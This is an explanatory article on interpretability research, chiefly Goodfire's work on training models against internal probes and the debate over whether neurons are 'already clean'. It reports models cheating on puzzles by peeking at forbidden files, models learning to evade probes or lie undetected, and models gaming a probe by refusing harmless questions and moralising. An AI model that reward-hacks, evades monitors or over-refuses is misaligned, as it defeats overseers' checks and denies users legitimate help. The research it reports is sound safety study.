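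The team then tested the models on 512 chess puzzles, with the best move in a forbidden file, without any further training.

| Training on number puzzles | Peeked, numbers | Solved honestly, numbers | Peeked, chess | Solved honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | — | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
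| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

A random direction used in place of the probe had no effect, which suggests that the probe's content mattered. Throwing out every run that involved peeking requires only a record of opened files, but it worked in just one of three attempts.

Cheating may be easier to correct on these puzzles than in real work. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn an honest method that earned as much reward as cheating. In ordinary programming tasks, cheating may be the only way to earn full marks, and the penalty for cheating would then work against the reward for full marks.

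The same paper tackles sycophancy with a different penalty. The researchers penalised the model for letting the concept of flattery influence which of two answers it preferred, but not for representing the concept, since a model may need to recognise flattery. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, this kept sycophancy at its earlier level while the model still gained the skills the training data taught. Filtering the data did little more than slow all learning, because few individual examples looked sycophantic.

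### Can a model learn to escape its detector?

Researchers have long worried that a model trained against a probe will learn to evade the probe while keeping the bad behaviour. The developer could then no longer use the probe as an independent check. According to Booth, this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

Experiments outside Goodfire support the worry. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg, at an Israeli university, trained text models so that a classifier could no longer read the writers' demographic traits from the models' activations, but a new classifier could still recover much of the information. In 2025 Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner deliberately trained language models to evade probes. The models easily evaded probes that judged one token at a time, but were less successful against probes that considered the whole text.

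Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay that preceded the hallucination paper, acknowledges that naive versions of the method have this problem. A training program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the score. If that calculation runs through the probe, the easiest way to lower a penalty may be to change the activations so that the probe no longer detects hallucinations. To avoid this, Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained could change its score only by writing different text. After training, the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations, though Prasad and colleagues accept that they might not after more training.

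The November paper tests the explanation. When the calculation ran through the cheating probe, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates, not much better than guessing. When the score was used only as part of the reward, accuracy stayed at 87% to 90%. In both cases, a new probe trained on the changed model reached 97% or 98%. In a longer experiment with harmful requests, the old probe eventually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, but a new probe recovered most of the signal.

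The researchers could retrain the probe because they had labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unnoticed tendency would lack. Retraining the probe regularly during the run can also make things worse. In a single run of a very small toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found and removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature. When they did this at least every ten steps, linear probes could barely detect the feature, but the network still used it, encoded in combinations with other features that only a more complicated probe could read. A developer who kept updating a simple probe might well mistake such a result for success.

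A model can still game the score through the text it writes, even when the copy is frozen. In the experiment with harmful requests, models trained against a frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of harmless test questions. With much longer training, they produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe rated as harmless.

To keep interpretability useful for audits, Goodfire also proposes that developers use tools that need little compute, such as autoencoders, during training and reserve slower, more expressive ones for a final examination. The tools used in that examination would then play no part in training. Goodfire acknowledges that the idea is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together. The November experiments support the proposal only partly, since a new probe of the same kind is hardly an independent tool. The tested models were also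 much smaller than frontier systems, roughly 1/300th the size according to Booth, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether the favourable results will hold at frontier scale.

### Did customers choose this problem?

Customer demand is a plausible reason for Goodfire's interest in training. Almost every business that uses a language model would like fewer hallucinations. In the interview summarised by Web Directions, Goodfire's staff called post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product, their "first big wedge". They also mentioned removing reward hacking, sycophancy and habits picked up during customisation. In its essay, the company also promises that models will learn faster from written feedback, which would make them more capable as well as safer.

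But others worked on the same problem without customers. Elazar and Goldberg wanted to prevent discrimination. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI found in 2025 that training with a lie detector could produce honest models or models that lied undetected, depending on the detector's accuracy and other settings. Goodfire's essay also gives a scientific reason for the company's choice, which is that training gives interpretability a measurable goal. The November paper also analyzes failed detectors at length, which a pure sales effort would probably have left out.

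Commercial demand therefore probably affects which faults Goodfire tackles first, and how many people work on them, more than whether anyone studies such training. Searches for a model's unknown aims are likely to be neglected, because they lack the labelled examples and buyers that exist for a known fault like hallucination.

Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, cites a 2023 report on outside researchers' access to AI models and says that academic researchers abandon questions that require seeing a model's internals. Their choice of problem then depends on what developers let them see, even if no developer pays them.

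### Are neural networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. It argues that most neurons have one main job, and that researchers wrongly concluded otherwise because they had poor tools and didn't think hard enough about what they saw. If he is right, researchers may be able to study neurons without first using autoencoders to untangle them.

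His best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, a Google image model from 2014. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues presented it as mixing unrelated concepts, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. He argues that other neurons acquire new meanings that grow out of earlier ones. One responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

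Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Working with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of the sample had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. In 2023, his team at OpenAI had been able to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

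With a sample of 500, chance could move the 70% by only about four points either way, so sampling error matters much less than the change in the test. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier post on LessWrong, explains where the 1.7% came from. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and only 5,203 of these explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

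A neuron can have one main job and still fail that test. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 1% of tokens that match its main meaning, while on all other tokens it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. The main meaning accounts for

0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99

of the variance, and the weak activity for

0.99 × 1.5² ≈ 2.23.

A perfect explanation of the neuron's main meaning would capture only 31% of the total, so the neuron would have counted as unexplained in 2023. But someone who looked mostly at its strongest responses would find it easy to interpret. Neither test is wrong, but comparing their results doesn't measure progress.

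Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If each pole had a 90% chance of being clean, independently of the other, about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those would still respond to two unrelated things. The newsletter thezvi therefore warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

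### Enthusiasm and doubt

The warmest praise came from OpenAI. An employee known online as roon suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, called its publication possibly one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, writing that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what they imply. thezvi quotes one observer who saw people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability celebrating, while interpretability researchers said the work was fine. OpenAI's leaders had been discussing a deal with Goodfire. Nothing suggests that roon or Ball praised the essay because of those talks, but their praise does not replace a technical review.

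Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. He also worries about neurons that do something different in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires with one for socks. Even a perfect label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would leave about 47 billion possible pairs to check.

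Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two other critics. Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's percentage, like Cammarata's, depends on what counts as understanding. But a shared commercial motive is unlikely to explain the critics' doubts, because they work for a rival company, a university and a non-profit, and Goodfire had thanked Nanda and Potts for comments on its earlier essay.

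The looseness that bothers Nanda is a real problem, because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any collection. Ball unintentionally illustrates this when he invents a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, then reveals that they all come from Italy. To guard against spurious themes, researchers could use each explanation to predict how a neuron will respond to new texts, then check whether explanations written for random collections do equally well. Other teams could run this test on GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, since both are open models.

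Later checks have added very little so far. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. In early November, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reported that South African academics had warned that the findings were unverified and had not been peer reviewed. Cammarata has promised a technical paper on modern language models. As of early December, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of his counts.

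Goodfire benefits if investors and customers believe that models are easy to read, and it let a bold essay circulate before the technical evidence was available. But Cammarata called his audits preliminary and his broadest conclusion highly speculative, and he later said that some people had taken his claims too far. His claims also contradicted his own earlier work.

Non-commercial research is also prone to exaggeration. Researchers at Apollo Research, then funded by donations, contributed to a 2023 paper whose title called autoencoder features "highly interpretable". According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after early successes with artificially simple models, but much of the clarity was gone by 2024 or 2025. Universities exaggerate in other fields too. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading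 British universities and found that 40% gave more direct advice than the underlying papers.

### What companies publish and what they keep

| Company | Publishes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Papers on Claude's internals and on its safety classifiers; a free library for tracing circuits in open models | Claude's weights and activations; its production probes |
| Google DeepMind | Papers, including negative results; the Gemma Scope autoencoders | Gemini's weights and activations; its production probes |
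| Goodfire | Papers, code and autoencoders for open models | Its platform and monitoring products; clients' confidential results |

Goodfire's published research is often easier to check than Anthropic's, because most of it concerns open models. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported Anthropic's 2025 discovery that Claude internally represented the word "rabbit" before writing the line of verse that ended with it. Other researchers can use Anthropic's library to look for similar planning in open models, but they can't repeat the experiment on Claude. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can train Qwen3.5-9B on Goodfire's puzzles, and Fel and colleagues link to their code.

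Eric Ho gives a commercial reason for this openness. He told Booth that as more people do interpretability, more will use Goodfire's platform.

Goodfire was less forthcoming in its essay on intentional design. The essay describes a model that learns mathematics from text written in pirate slang. Simply removing the pirate direction from each training update fails, it says, because the model still learns the slang another way. It says some algorithms can teach the mathematics without the slang, but doesn't specify which. It credits several published methods as inspiration, and the November paper disclosed much more nine months later. A delay like this gives a company a head start without hiding the science permanently.

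Companies can also have safety reasons for secrecy. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, because a customer could have strengthened them. Those features might be especially useful to safety researchers, who could ask Goodfire for access. The precaution was reasonable, but it let Goodfire decide who could study the features.

### Does research double as advertising?

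In an essay, Moller argues that selling interpretability does change what is studied and published, and points to a "Try Claude" button at the top of an Anthropic research post about emotion concepts in its model. The essay doesn't accuse Anthropic of fabricating anything, but says that bias enters through emphasis and that each result also suggests people should trust the company that made the system with it. It makes a similar point about Goodfire, which sells a way of seeing models rather than the models themselves. The essay also promotes Moller's new publication about who gets to explain AI, and ends by inviting readers to subscribe.

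The complaint is accurate about the motive but hard to use as a test of quality. Reassuring results promote the company's product and, on Moller's account, alarming ones promote its expertise, so any result can count as advertising. Better tests are whether a company publishes findings that go against its interests and whether outsiders can check them. Google DeepMind did well on both when it reported that autoencoders it had spent a year developing, and had already given away, performed poorly. Anthropic published an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showing that a perfect safety score was misleading, although outsiders couldn't repeat the work.

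Publicity can also make it harder to tell whether an opinion of a result is independent. Goodfire showed its November paper exclusively to TIME before publication. TIME's co-chair and owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Goodfire, as the article discloses. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told the magazine that the technique could be a breakthrough, and that its usefulness would depend on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting a model's internal patterns. The paper thanks her for reading the manuscript. Such help is normal among academics and doesn't make her opinion insincere, but TIME's readers would have learned more from a researcher who had no part in the work.

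Grant-funded researchers also advertise, since they need donors and future grants, but they usually have no product to protect, which is why Neuronpedia and SAE Lens are free. They can still have to keep results secret when they need a developer's permission. Transluce, for example, had to agree not to publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models.
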